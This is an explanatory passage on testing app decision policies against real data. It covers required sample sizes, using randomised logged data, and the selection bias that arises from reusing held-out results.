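Such a test can need more real data than the training did. Reliably detecting the smoking app's 0.65-point benefit from feedback takes about 280 people per policy, if individual efforts have a standard deviation of 2.75. With 50 people per policy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.1 points either way, so finding no difference would not rule out a benefit of that size. The developer should decide in advance which policy to use if the test is inconclusive. If a wrong action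 could hurt someone, the developer should choose the policy that doesn't depend on the generator.

The test needs less real data if it concentrates on states where the two policies disagree. A policy that always sends feedback differs from the one computed from the trial's data in only two of the 12 states, so testing them on everyone would mostly compare identical decisions. If later rewards matter, though, the test must run long enough to measure them for each person.

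Recorded data can replace a new experiment if the old policy sometimes took each of the relevant actions and the developer knows how often. An app can collect such data by making a small share of its decisions at random and storing the probability of each action. The random decisions also supply the real samples that keep a learner from getting stuck on a wrong starting estimate.

The held-out results stop being a reliable test if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of a prompt lead to equally good policies, and the developer tests each policy on 50 different people. The policy that scores highest will look about 0.6 points better than it is, an error nearly as large as the whole benefit of feedback. The developer can use those results to pick a version, but needs to test it on new people to find out whether it works.
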